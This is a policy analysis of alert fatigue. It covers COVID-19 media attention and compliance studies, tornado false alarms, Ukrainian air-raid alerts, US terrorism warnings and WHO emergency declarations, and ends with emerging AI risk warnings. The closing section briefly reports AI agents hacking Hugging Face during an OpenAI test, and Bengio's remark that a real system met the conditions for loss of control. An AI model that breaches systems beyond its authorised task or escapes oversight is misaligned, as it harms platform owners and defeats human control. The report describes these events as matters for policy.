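COVID-19 is a cleaner test of the effect of duration, because researchers could follow the same countries through a single emergency. *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gozzi, Tizzani and colleagues, 2020) covers Italy, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada from February to May 2020. It compares about 228,000 news articles and 13,000 news videos with public attention, measured by comments on Reddit's coronavirus forum and 278 million views of related Wikipedia pages.

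In all four countries, attention peaked before news coverage and infections did. It then fell sharply while both remained high. The researchers tested three explanations for the level of attention: the number of new infections in the country, the amount of news, and the amount of news combined with a "memory" of earlier news. The last model has the form

attention = a × current news + b × remembered news

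where remembered news is a running total in which older articles gradually count for less. If b is negative, a given amount of news attracts less attention when people have already seen a lot of it.

The estimate of b was negative in every country, for both Reddit and Wikipedia. In the United States, a was 1.03 and b was −0.51 for Reddit comments. Infections alone explained between 27% and 52% of the variation in Reddit comments, depending on the country. News explained between 68% and 83%, and adding memory raised this to between 82% and 90%.

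This is good evidence that attention became saturated within weeks, but it doesn't show that people had become tired or complacent. They may have paid less attention because further coverage told them little they didn't already know. Someone who has read the Wikipedia article on coronavirus, for example, has little reason to read it again the next day. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young men, and some may have moved their conversations to other forums.

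Readership fell in China too. *Emergency Response and Risk Communication Effects of Local Media* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) analysed 157,283 articles that government bodies and news organisations posted on the social media app WeChat in February 2020. About 95% were about the pandemic, and the average number of readers per article fell over the month. The researchers attribute this to an "information reception fatigue period", but they did not ask readers why they had stopped reading. New infections were also falling, so people had less reason to read.

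Their data do contain weak evidence that repetition matters. Accounts that published the most articles had fewer readers per article than accounts that published a moderate number. But accounts that posted more often, sometimes with several articles in one post, had more readers per article. Readers may have been tired of similar articles rather than of hearing from the authorities, though busier accounts may also differ in other ways.

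### Duration: obeying COVID-19 rules

It matters more that people keep protecting themselves than that they keep reading. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with data on phone movements from 124 countries. The researchers followed behaviour until late 2020, using the first 30 days after each country's first compulsory measure as a baseline. They adjusted for how strict the rules were, so that going out more because the government had allowed it would not count as disobedience.

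| Behaviour | Change after 5–6 months | Change at the end of the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | +0.73 | +0.99 |
| Time spent at home (percentage points) | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues (percentage points) | +19.3 | +15.6 |

People kept their distance less as the months passed, but they wore masks more. General weariness with the emergency should have weakened both habits. A better explanation is that wearing a mask is a small nuisance, while staying away from friends and work becomes harder the longer it goes on. Masks also became easier to buy, and wearing one became a social norm.

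The decline in distancing also slowed and then partly reversed around October and November. After the researchers adjusted for deaths, temperature and searches about COVID-19, distancing regained only 5% to 13% of the earlier fall, depending on the measure. So part of the reversal probably came from people responding to a growing danger, as they would if they were still paying attention.

Petherick and colleagues point out a problem with the cost explanation. If people gave up distancing because they could no longer afford it, distancing should have declined most in poor countries, but visits to shops and leisure venues rose by 21.5 percentage points in high-income countries and 14.7 in low-income ones. However, poorer countries had cut their visits much less to begin with. Many people who could not afford to stay at home may never have done so, leaving fewer people to give up distancing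 later.

Distrust of institutions does not seem to explain the decline either, since the decline was about as steep in countries with little trust in institutions as in those with more. Trust between individuals mattered more. In countries where it was low, visits to shops and leisure venues rose by up to 24 percentage points above the baseline, compared with 15 points where it was high. People may be less willing to make sacrifices if they suspect their neighbours are not.

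The researchers expected a steady decline but did not find one. They concluded that fatigue was one of several possible explanations for what they found. Their study could not separate these explanations because it observed people's behavior without experimentally changing how long the rules lasted.

Psychologists Susan Michie, Robert West and Nigel Harvey had already argued in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19* (The BMJ, 2020) that British surveys did not show the continuing decline that fatigue should cause. The share of people who reported following every rule had fallen at first but had hardly changed since July, and most people still followed most of the rules. Only about 20% of people with symptoms isolated themselves, but that figure had been low throughout the pandemic, so fatigue, which should grow over time, could not easily explain it.

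They also thought the label could hide problems a government might be able to fix. Some people could not isolate because they had to work or look after their families, and others found the rules confusing. Trust in the government dropped in late May after it defended an adviser, Dominic Cummings, who many people believed had broken the rules. If people comply less for one of these reasons, telling them to persevere is unlikely to help.

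The article covered only one country, relied on self-reports, and appeared in October 2020, before the long second winter of restrictions. But both sides describe the same pattern, an early fall followed by a levelling off. They disagree mainly about whether "fatigue" is a reasonable name for it when nobody has shown that tiredness was the cause.

A later Dutch study, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, supports the sceptics. It used six surveys of 20,475 people between December 2020 and March 2022. Adherence differed between measures but was mostly stable. Support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules. But the surveys began nine months into the pandemic, so they could not detect people who had already stopped following the rules.

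Evidence also suggests that pandemic fatigue is a real state of mind. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* reports surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, in which those who felt more fatigue reported following fewer recommendations. This link is partly built into the definition, which counts a lack of motivation to follow the recommendations as fatigue. An accompanying experiment with 1,584 people is more persuasive because when researchers manipulated this lack of motivation, people's intention to comply also changed. The experiment shows that feeling fed up can reduce the intention to comply, but not that a long emergency makes people fed up or that they act on the intention.

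Other researchers have varied the duration of restrictions, but only in hypothetical cases. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which a lockdown's length reduced public acceptance more than its extent or flexibility did. People in a Spanish survey were also less willing to accept a longer confinement. These results fit well with the explanation that people object to the burden of long restrictions, because they objected before they had lived through them and could grow tired.

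### False alarms: tornado warnings

American tornado warnings are useful for studying lost credibility because they are frequent, mostly false and easy to check. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. After adjusting for tornado strength and other factors that affect casualties, they found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

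This is the strongest evidence that false alarms can be deadly, but it is indirect because the study counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Tornadoes may be harder to predict in places with many false alarms, and those tornadoes may also be harder to escape for reasons the analysis missed.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done in response. Residents of counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have protected themselves. But a county's actual rate did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. If false alarms were making people distrust the warnings, one would expect them to notice that there were more of them. People may learn from experience without being able to estimate the rate, or some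 other difference between the counties may explain the result.

Many people also define a false alarm differently from forecasters. Some respondents counted a tornado that missed their own property as one, and others thought the term meant that a siren had gone off by accident.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no sign that false alarms or repeated warnings made people complacent. In four online surveys of 4,162 people across the southeastern United States, neither a county's real false alarm rate nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. As in the earlier survey, residents' beliefs about false alarms were unrelated to the real rate, and residents generally overestimated how accurate warnings were.

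In one odd result, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, as were people who thought the alerts were more accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously. That would make perceived false alarms a poor measure of distrust.

The survey's failure to find an effect is weaker evidence than the survey's size suggests. False alarms were common almost everywhere in the sample, averaging about 87% of warnings over five years. For roughly 30% of respondents, every warning in their county had been false. The study therefore had few people from places with accurate warnings for comparison. It also relied on respondents' own accounts of what they had done.

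The cry-wolf effect remains plausible, but these studies don't settle whether it exists. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes only a few minutes, so under the cost-loss rule it can be worth doing even if most warnings are false. The effect might be easier to find for advice that is more burdensome to follow, such as closing a business.

Evidence from tornado warnings may also understate the damage from a famous false alarm. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody officially tells the public when a tornado warning was false, so many people may never find out. But critics of the swine flu declaration used newspapers and a parliamentary hearing to accuse WHO of exaggerating.

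### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The most detailed study of alerts losing their effect looked at air-raid alerts in Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine began sending these alerts through a phone app as well as by siren. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to measure how people reacted to more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022.

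Researchers compared how far people moved in the ten minutes before each alert and the thirty minutes after it. Since people could not know exactly when an alert would come, a sudden change at that moment was probably a response to it. On average, movement increased sharply after an alert, but the response was much weaker from July to September than in March and April.

Unlike most researchers in this field, they then tested several explanations:

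- **Better shelters nearby.** People might have moved less because they had found a basement close by. But the phones' altitude readings fell after alerts in the early months and hardly changed in the later ones, so people were not simply going underground instead.
- **Sheltering at home.** The government had advised people who could not reach a shelter to put two walls between themselves and the outside. But the response also declined among people who were away from home or travelling throughout the alert.
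- **False alarms.** The researchers compared places with high and low rates of false alarms over the previous two weeks. The response declined about equally in both.
- **Time under alert.** They also compared people who had spent more and less time under alert in the previous three weeks. Both groups responded about equally in March and April, but later the response fell further among those with more exposure.

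The researchers conclude that alert fatigue was the main cause. They estimate that responses to the alerts prevented casualties equal to 35% to 45% of those recorded. If people had kept responding as strongly as at first, they could have avoided 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties. These estimates assume that the link between movement and safety in the early months still held after the fighting and the weapons had changed.

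The study has strong evidence that the response fell, but weaker evidence that fatigue was the reason. It tests the effect of false alarms by comparing places, so it could miss what people learned everywhere. In March 2022 nobody knew how likely an explosion nearby was after an alert. By September, most Ukrainians had survived many alerts unharmed and might reasonably have lowered their estimate of the risk, wherever they lived.

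The study also didn't test whether the disruption caused by sheltering affects how people respond. Each trip to a shelter interrupts work or sleep, and people who have spent more hours under alert have already had more of these interruptions. They might therefore respond less even if every new siren still frightened them.

People still paid some attention, however. On days when the government also issued a special nationwide warning, such as around Independence Day, people responded about 50% more strongly than to similar alerts in the same period. An unusual warning can revive a response that habituation has weakened, but these warnings also gave people new information, because they were based on intelligence that an attack was especially likely. People closer to the front line also responded more strongly, although their response had declined too by the last period.

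Other evidence from Ukraine suggests that alerts can still affect behaviour when people do not run for shelter. In *Sleepless Nights, Safer Roads?*, Mykhailyshyna found that each extra hour of night-time alerts in the western city of Lviv was associated with about 10% fewer traffic accidents the next day. The drop was largest in accidents linked to risky driving, which suggests that people drove more carefully, though they may also have made fewer trips.

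More than four years into the war, some Ukrainians rush to shelters when air raid sirens sound and others ignore them, Reuters reports in *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026). The child panics at the sirens because an explosion hit her home. For people like her, repeated alerts may strengthen the response, as repetition can in Gershman's model of habituation when a stimulus seems dangerous.

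### An alert that never switched off: US terrorism warnings

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced a colour-coded scale for the threat of terrorism. It had five levels: low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) and severe (red). The government never used the bottom two. It raised the nationwide level from yellow to orange five times by the end of 2003, and each time lowered it again within a few weeks.

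After January 2004 the nationwide level stayed at yellow until the government abolished the scale in 2011. In those years the government raised the level only for particular targets, such as financial buildings in 2004 and public transport in 2005. It raised the level for air travel in August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners, and then kept it at orange for almost five years. Passengers who heard at the airport that the threat level was orange couldn't tell from this whether that day was more dangerous than any other.

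The system that replaced the scale in April 2011 was meant to avoid this. Its alerts had to carry an end date and, where possible, describe a specific threat. But the Department of Homeland Security set such a high threshold for alerts that it issued none in the first four years. In December 2015 it added bulletins, which were less urgent notices about general trends in terrorism. These also had end dates, usually a few months away.

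The department then renewed them repeatedly. It issued nine bulletins in a row between December 2015 and July 2019, each replacing the last around the time it was due to expire. After a gap in 2020, it issued another eight between January 2021 and May 2023. Despite their end dates, the bulletins formed two long runs of warnings, but both runs eventually ended, unlike the yellow alert, which never ended while the old scale existed.

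This history shows how easily officials can leave an alert on. People will blame officials who lower the level before an attack, but probably not those who renew it once more. The history does not show how the public responded, because the level hardly changed and researchers had few chances to compare behaviour before and after. The case for signal decay here is therefore based on logic, not observed behaviour.

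### The missing test of WHO's declarations

No study appears to have isolated the effect of calling an outbreak a PHEIC. The nearest is *Expressions of pandemic fatigue on digital platforms* (White, Ishizumi and colleagues, 2024), by a team led from WHO. The team searched English-language social media from the three months around the mpox declaration of 23 July 2022 for expressions of fatigue with health emergencies, and found almost 1.5 million posts.

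The number of such posts was above average for four weeks around the declaration. Some people responded to the news with "Yawn", while others complained about the number of crises or compared mpox with COVID-19 to argue that both were exaggerated. These reactions suggest that one emergency can affect how people respond to the next.

But the declaration cannot have caused the initial rise, because posts peaked in the week beginning 14 July, before Tedros declared the emergency. They were then 31% above the average for the whole period, and by the week of the declaration they had fallen about 5% from that peak. COVID-19 caused some of the peaks, and the researchers closely analysed only the 1% of posts with the most engagement. They also searched for expressions of fatigue, so their data cannot show how many people took the declaration seriously.

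A survey experiment could directly test the effect of the label by giving randomly chosen groups the same description of an outbreak and telling only some of them that WHO had declared an international emergency. Researchers could also tell some people beforehand that polio has had this status since 2014. If the label had less effect on those people, it would support the worry that the polio emergency weakens other emergency declarations. The most useful participants would be health officials and donors, since these declarations are mainly addressed to them.

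Researchers could also run a rougher test on past decisions by comparing news coverage and donations after each of the four committee meetings on Ebola in the eastern DRC. Only the last meeting led to a declaration, but the outbreak had also grown by then, which could explain some of any difference.

### Which mechanisms have good support?

Of the four mechanisms set out earlier, the burden of complying has the best support. It explains why people kept wearing masks but gave up distancing, and why the length of a lockdown mattered so much to people who were only imagining one. Competition between emergencies has less support. It may have reduced interest in later Ebola outbreaks, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of how far away and how large those outbreaks were.

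There is good but mostly indirect evidence that people pay less attention to repeated or unending alerts because the alerts contain less new information. Attention to COVID-19 fell sharply while news coverage stayed high, as we would expect if each new story added less information. Ukrainians also responded more strongly to warnings that contained new information. This explanation needs less evidence than the others, because an alert that stays the same whatever happens cannot inform anyone. It is still uncertain how much the loss of information changes people's behaviour.

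Habituation is well established in the laboratory, and it may also explain why the response to alerts in Ukraine fell most among people with the most exposure. But no field study described here has tested for its distinctive signs, such as recovery after a quiet period or a stronger response to an alert that merely looks different. The Ukrainian alerts came far more often than WHO's quarterly reviews of polio, so they are a poor guide to how people respond to those reviews.

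Critics of the swine flu declaration most feared that false alarms would make people trust warnings less, but the evidence for this is more divided than the evidence for the other explanations. More people died in tornadoes where false alarms were common, but surveys disagree about whether false alarms change what people do. In Ukraine, the response declined just as much where the alerts had been more accurate. These studies suggest that people can stop responding to an agency's warnings even if the warnings are right. They don't show that WHO can issue false alarms without harm, because none of them examined a single, highly publicised alarm that asked people to make large sacrifices.

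## What has been done to keep health emergency declarations meaningful?

WHO and its member states have tried to make emergency declarations more informative. They added a level above the PHEIC after failing to agree on one below it. WHO also issued longer-lasting advice on COVID-19 and mpox that doesn't require an emergency, ended emergencies while some risk remained, and published fuller reasons for its decisions. None of these changes lowers the cost of following WHO's advice, even though cost is the best-supported reason why people stop following it. The polio emergency has continued throughout.

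### An alert below the emergency

A PHEIC has no intermediate level, so when an outbreak is worrying but still small, WHO has to either declare a full emergency or raise no formal alarm. An intermediate alert would let WHO warn governments earlier. It could also protect the PHEIC's credibility, because more false alarms would happen at the lower level, where responding should cost less.

In 2016, a committee reviewing the IHR for WHO after the West African Ebola epidemic proposed an "International Public Health Alert" of this kind. The committee also advised against amending the IHR, so WHO would have had to create the alert under the existing rules, and it did not. *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) describes a proposal by other experts to divide the PHEIC itself into three levels. Level 1 would mean a high-risk outbreak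 in one country that might spread abroad, level 2 limited spread in several countries, and level 3 large clusters in several countries with continuing local transmission.

A committee that reviewed the IHR during COVID-19 was more sceptical. According to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* (2021), it accepted that an intermediate alert might help governments prepare in proportion to the risk. Governments might also share information sooner if the alert did not bring the travel restrictions that tend to follow a PHEIC. But the committee pointed out that another alert level would not make governments follow advice they were already ignoring, and that it could mislead them about an outbreak that was still confined to one region but needed the whole world's attention.

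The committee preferred that WHO publish its risk assessments more assertively, perhaps as a "World Alert and Response Notice". It also suggested replacing the abbreviation PHEIC, which people sometimes pronounce "fake", but WHO still uses it.

Governments took up the idea of new alerts when they began negotiating amendments to the IHR. The United States wanted WHO to be able to declare intermediate alerts and regional emergencies, and South Korea, New Zealand, Russia and India made similar proposals, according to *WHO* (2023), a report by Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the American position. Many developing countries and some richer ones objected because they feared the extra alerts would make decisions about PHEICs more political. The group also complained that the American text did not specify what help should follow an alert.

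The experts who reviewed the proposals for WHO also had doubts. WHO's *Reference document* (2023) records their view that there was "limited or mixed evidence" on whether graded alerts in other fields improved the response. They saw no need for a "potential PHEIC", because the definition of a PHEIC already covers events that are only potentially serious. They also thought WHO's Event Information Site, where it shares information with governments, already served as an intermediate alert. The site is a good way to inform officials, but it is a poor substitute for a public warning because it is meant for governments.

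A version of the idea survived until the last weeks of the negotiations. The draft of April 2024 would have let the Director-General issue an "early action alert", with non-binding advice, about an event he had decided was not a PHEIC. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law who sat on the expert committee, wanted to go further, with a series of rising alerts. *Will new global health rules help make the world safer?* (Ravelo, 2024) adds that such a series would save WHO from being accused of crying wolf, as it was over swine flu.

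Governments dropped the early action alert before adopting the amendments. Berman and Sharma connect this with governments' reluctance to share information that might damage their reputation or trade. They had a recent reason to worry, because when South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in 2021, several rich countries banned travellers from southern Africa without waiting for WHO to declare anything new. A milder alert might not protect a country that reports an outbreak, since the news alone can lead other countries to close their borders.

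### A level above the emergency

The amendments that governments did adopt created the "pandemic emergency", which PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, describes as "a higher level of alarm". It is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that does three things, or is at high risk of doing them:

- It spreads widely to and within several countries.
- It exceeds what health systems in those countries can handle.
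- It causes substantial social or economic disruption.

The disease must also require a rapid and enhanced international response that involves whole governments and societies. The Director-General decides whether it meets these conditions using the same procedure as for an ordinary PHEIC. South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, reports that the new level does not apply everywhere because the United States and a few other countries rejected the amendments.

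The new level responds to a problem from early 2020. WHO declared COVID-19 a PHEIC on 30 January. CIDRAP's *WHA approves new IHR amendments, resets timeline for pandemic agreement negotiations* reports that, according to an independent panel that reviewed the response, many countries did not heed the warning until WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic in March. The word "pandemic" may have alarmed governments more than "PHEIC" did, but the virus had also spread much further by March, so they might have acted then whatever WHO called it.

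The definition of a pandemic emergency avoids one of the mistakes behind the swine flu backlash. Unlike the old flu phases, it depends on how much damage a disease does as well as how far it spreads. A mild virus that reached every country without overwhelming hospitals should not qualify. WHO could still raise a false alarm, because it can declare a pandemic emergency over a high risk that never materialises.

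Gostin had the opposite worry, telling Ravelo that by the time WHO declares a pandemic emergency, "it's really almost too late to do anything about it". The words "at high risk" partly address this concern because they allow WHO to declare one before hospitals fill up. But officials may still want strong evidence before they use their most serious label.

It is unclear what a pandemic emergency adds to an ordinary PHEIC. Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, call its legal consequences "largely uncertain" at present. WHO's duty to help countries get vaccines and treatments already applies in an ordinary PHEIC. The move from phase 5 to phase 6 in 2009 had a similar problem, because it alarmed people without changing the main actions WHO asked of governments.

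The new status could matter more if the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty, takes effect. Burci, Strobeyko and Morich (2024) explain in *Global Health Law Reforms* that a pandemic emergency may trigger obligations under that treaty, which must first be ratified. Its negotiators have discussed sharing vaccines and other products in return for access to virus samples. Consequences like these would give governments a reason to take the status seriously. They would also make a declaration worth money to some companies and countries, which might revive the suspicions that arose when phase 6 triggered vaccine contracts.

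#### Does the new level weaken the old one?

A PHEIC used to be the most serious alarm in the IHR. It now ranks below a pandemic emergency, so WHO has to announce when an emergency falls short of the top level. When Tedros declared the Ebola emergency in May 2026, he also determined that it did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, according to WHO (2026). This was useful to know because Ebola was unlikely to spread around the world as COVID-19 had. But a donor or minister in a distant country might also have taken it as permission to do less.

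There is little sign that a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) lost force with Ebola because it was no longer the top level of alert. Several governments still reacted within days, though often with travel bans, and people searched for "Ebola" slightly more than in 2018–2020. But nobody can tell from this how they would have reacted if the PHEIC had still been the top level.

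One proposal would explicitly lower the PHEIC's rank. Hemmat and Amri (2025), who studied how WHO's emergency committees explain their decisions, suggest that an event might only have to be "unusual or unexpected" to qualify as an ordinary PHEIC, with the word "extraordinary" reserved for pandemic emergencies on the scale of swine flu in 2009 or COVID-19. Governments would have to amend the IHR again. The new definition would match recent practice more closely, but it would also make a PHEIC easier to declare, and therefore weaker evidence of danger.

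No pandemic emergency is currently in effect, so if WHO declares one, people will be able to tell that something has changed. That is an advantage over the PHEIC, which is still permanently in effect because of polio. Adding the new level does not make the PHEIC itself more informative, just as the two levels above yellow on the American terrorism scale did not make a permanent yellow alert more informative.

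### Advice without an emergency

Standing recommendations are meant for diseases that remain dangerous for years after they stop being a surprise. In early 2023, the experts who reviewed the proposed amendments noted that WHO had considered using standing recommendations for polio and COVID-19 but had not done so.

COVID-19 soon showed how the change could work. When Tedros ended that emergency in May 2023, WHO still rated the global risk as high, though it saw evidence that the risk was falling as more people became immune (*Statement on the fifteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency*, 2023). Hemmat and Amri point out that the committee justified the ending partly by finding that COVID-19 was no longer "an unusual or unexpected event". This reasoning allowed an emergency to end before the danger was over. A disease can stop meeting that description just by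 becoming familiar, and polio, now in the thirteenth year of its emergency, would be hard to describe as unusual or unexpected.

In August 2023, three months after the COVID-19 and mpox emergencies ended, WHO issued standing recommendations for both diseases. The COVID-19 recommendations were initially due to run until 30 April 2025 and the mpox recommendations until 20 August 2024. WHO could change or end either set sooner, according to ASIL Insights. Both periods were much longer than the three months allowed for temporary recommendations, but each had an end date when WHO had to decide what to do next.

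Under this arrangement, WHO loses some powers that depend on a PHEIC. It also loses the public signal of a declaration, since few people will notice an update to routine advice. Losing that signal would be serious in a fast-moving outbreak, but it matters less when a disease has been an emergency for so long that the signal has already weakened.

We know less about whether governments follow standing recommendations than about how WHO issues them. Temporary and standing recommendations are both non-binding, so a government that ignored WHO's advice during an emergency has no new legal reason to follow it afterwards. Compliance might fall if ministers conclude that the danger has passed, or it might hold up better because routine advice can ask for measures that health services are able to sustain. Researchers could compare what each country did before and after the switch from temporary to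 standing recommendations, but they would need to account for the disease becoming less common or less severe.

WHO has not made this change for polio. Member states could also start the process by proposing standing recommendations, according to ASIL Insights. The procedure is slow, but polio has been an emergency since 2014, so there has been plenty of time for it.

### Ending an emergency and declaring it again

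Mpox is the best test so far of what happens when WHO ends an emergency and the disease comes back. The first mpox emergency ended on 11 May 2023. Fifteen months later, on 14 August 2024, WHO declared another after mpox surged in more than a dozen African countries.

WHO arguably ended the first mpox emergency too early. Mpox had circulated in parts of Africa for decades and was still spreading there in May 2023. Ending the emergency may have signalled to donors and vaccine manufacturers that they could move on, just when African countries needed their help. Hemmat and Amri also found that the committee recommended the ending without explicitly going through the three legal criteria. It relied mainly on a large fall in cases and on its view that mpox now needed long-term management.

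Standing recommendations did not prevent the resurgence of mpox either. WHO's recommendations had been in force for almost a year before the second declaration, but advice alone had not brought enough money, vaccines or attention to stop the disease from spreading.

In WHO's defence, the second emergency involved a new variant, which scientists identified only after the first emergency had ended. Keeping that emergency in force would not have prevented the variant from emerging, though it might have kept more people looking for it.

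Ending the first emergency also allowed WHO to declare a new one in August 2024. Otherwise, the first would have been more than two years old by then, and WHO could only have renewed it, perhaps with stronger wording. People could easily have missed that. Polio's emergency status stayed the same when cases rose after 2017, so it didn't alert people to the increase.

After the second declaration, WHO's African office and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, agreed on a joint plan for the continent by September 2024. Health services expanded testing and vaccination, though they remained short of money and supplies. The declaration probably helped, but it was not the only cause, because the outbreak was growing and Africa CDC had also raised an alarm.

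WHO's decision in May 2023 to end the mpox emergency looks easier to defend for the world as a whole than for central Africa, because a global fall in cases could hide a local epidemic that had never stopped. But ending an emergency need not be final. Tedros declared mpox an emergency again despite the embarrassment of reversing himself, and ended the second emergency after 13 months. This is an encouraging precedent for an agency that fears ending an alert too soon, provided it watches the disease closely enough to act again in time.

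### Clearer reasons

If WHO explains why it declares, extends or ends an emergency, people can judge the decision themselves and learn something even from a renewal. Its early explanations were often too brief for this. Hemmat and Amri examined 101 statements that ten emergency committees issued between April 2009 and November 2023. Seven of those committees considered events that became PHEICs.

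Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and have averaged 2,992 since. The shortest one mentioned in the study, from the swine flu emergency, has 217 words. COVID-19's unusual complexity may explain some of the increase, but statements on other diseases also grew longer. The last polio statement in the study, from 2023, has about 3,500 words.

Emergency statements have also begun to explain how an event meets the three legal conditions for a declaration. Most statements before and during the COVID-19 emergency did not do this for all three. The COVID-19 committee first referred to all three when it recommended ending the emergency. The mpox committee was the first to discuss each condition in detail while considering whether to declare an emergency. It also published its members' disagreements, following the 2021 review committee's recommendation that committees report divergent views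 instead of having to reach a consensus. WHO was still explaining each condition when it declared the Ebola emergency in 2026.

Earlier committees had applied the conditions inconsistently, which made WHO's threshold for a declaration hard to work out. The swine flu committee did not call the outbreak extraordinary when it supported a declaration, but it later justified ending the emergency by saying the event was no longer extraordinary. During the Ebola outbreak in the eastern DRC, the committee called the event extraordinary and saw a risk of international spread, yet advised against a PHEIC because it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response.

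Some committees also gave reasons that are not among the legal conditions for an emergency. When the committee on Ebola in the eastern DRC finally supported a declaration in July 2019, it cited the first case in the city of Goma and also wanted the world "to take notice". At its 14th meeting, the COVID-19 committee supported continuing the emergency partly to "maintain global attention". The polio committee had reasoned similarly in 2018, when it worried about complacency.

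This is understandable, since attracting attention is one of a declaration's main purposes. But the experts who reviewed the proposed amendments wrote that both declaring and continuing a PHEIC should depend on the criteria in the IHR.

In Hemmat and Amri's study, one researcher coded all the statements by hand, and another reader might have disagreed about when a committee had properly justified a condition. The study also relied on published statements, so it cannot show whether the early committees reasoned poorly or just wrote little down. It did not test whether longer explanations made anyone trust WHO more or respond differently.

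Length can make a statement less clear. Few people outside the field will read 3,500 words to find out what has changed since the last polio meeting. A long statement is more useful if it makes clear what evidence would have led the committee to the opposite decision. Hemmat and Amri call for a standard interpretation of the three conditions, which would help with this. They also call for WHO to explain how committees vote and settle disagreements. The 2024 amendments did not provide a standard interpretation. They added four more conditions for a pandemic emergency, one of which partly overlaps with the existing condition on international spread.

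### When several agencies raise the alarm

The European Union and Africa CDC both gained the power to declare health emergencies in 2022, while WHO was trying to make its own declarations clearer. Africa CDC first used this power on 13 August 2024, when it declared mpox a "Public Health Emergency of Continental Security" one day before WHO made its own declaration.

African health leaders had good reasons to want their own power to declare emergencies. WHO had been slow to act on Ebola in 2014, and African countries had waited a long time for vaccines during COVID-19. *From PHEIC to PHECs* calls the new power a "pivotal development" in global health and notes long-standing criticism of how WHO's emergency committees are composed and make decisions. A regional agency may also recognise a regional crisis sooner. In a sense, Africa now has the regional alert that governments declined to add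 to the IHR.

The more independent a second alarm is of the first, the more evidence it adds. In the earlier example, an alarm from the better agency raised the probability of danger from 5% to 32%. If another equally good agency reaches its decision independently and also sounds the alarm, the probability rises to 81%. If the second agency just copies the first, the probability stays at 32%.

The two mpox declarations were somewhere in between. Africa CDC and WHO had separate expert panels, but both reviewed the same outbreak and much of the same data. Africa CDC may also have pressured WHO to act, though this is unlikely to be the only reason WHO declared an emergency, because it could hardly have organised a committee meeting overnight.

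A bigger difficulty is that the two declarations do not mean the same thing. Africa CDC's statute neither defines a continental emergency nor sets criteria for declaring one. The experts who advised the agency on mpox had to write their own definition and criteria, and a future panel could choose different ones. The mpox criteria covered nine areas, including the severity of the disease, the supply of health products and public concern.

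WHO's expert committee warned in 2023 that regional emergencies might fragment the response. In 2024 the two agencies largely avoided this by agreeing on a joint plan and budget within weeks. The risk may be greater when an emergency ends than when it begins, because each agency decides separately when to stop. If one ends its emergency while the other continues, both may be right about their own area, but people who hear only the headlines won't know which agency to believe.

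## Which AI warnings could stay in force for years?

The risk levels that some AI developers assign to their own models are the AI warnings most likely to last as long as the polio emergency, because they describe what a model can do. Some governments also require developers to report incidents, but those reports describe events, which normally end. No international body can declare an AI emergency as WHO can for disease.

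### No AI equivalent of the PHEIC

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on a shared framework for managing AI risks. He proposed common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His list did not include a power to declare an emergency. He urged states to develop the framework within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

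Two weeks earlier, nine heads of state and government and nine companies had signed a declaration that deals more directly with alerts. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) calls rapid alert systems "essential". The signatories also saw value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. But they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration does not specify who would raise an alert or how one would end.

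OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, but the United States and China were not among the original signatories. By the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

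The UN has a scientific panel on AI that can issue warnings. It published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, after AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test by OpenAI. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that people could lose control of an AI system if it has an unintended goal, is able to pursue that goal, and operates somewhere that lets it do so. He said a real system had met all three conditions that summer. A brief like this can influence governments, but it does not declare an emergency that someone must later renew or end.

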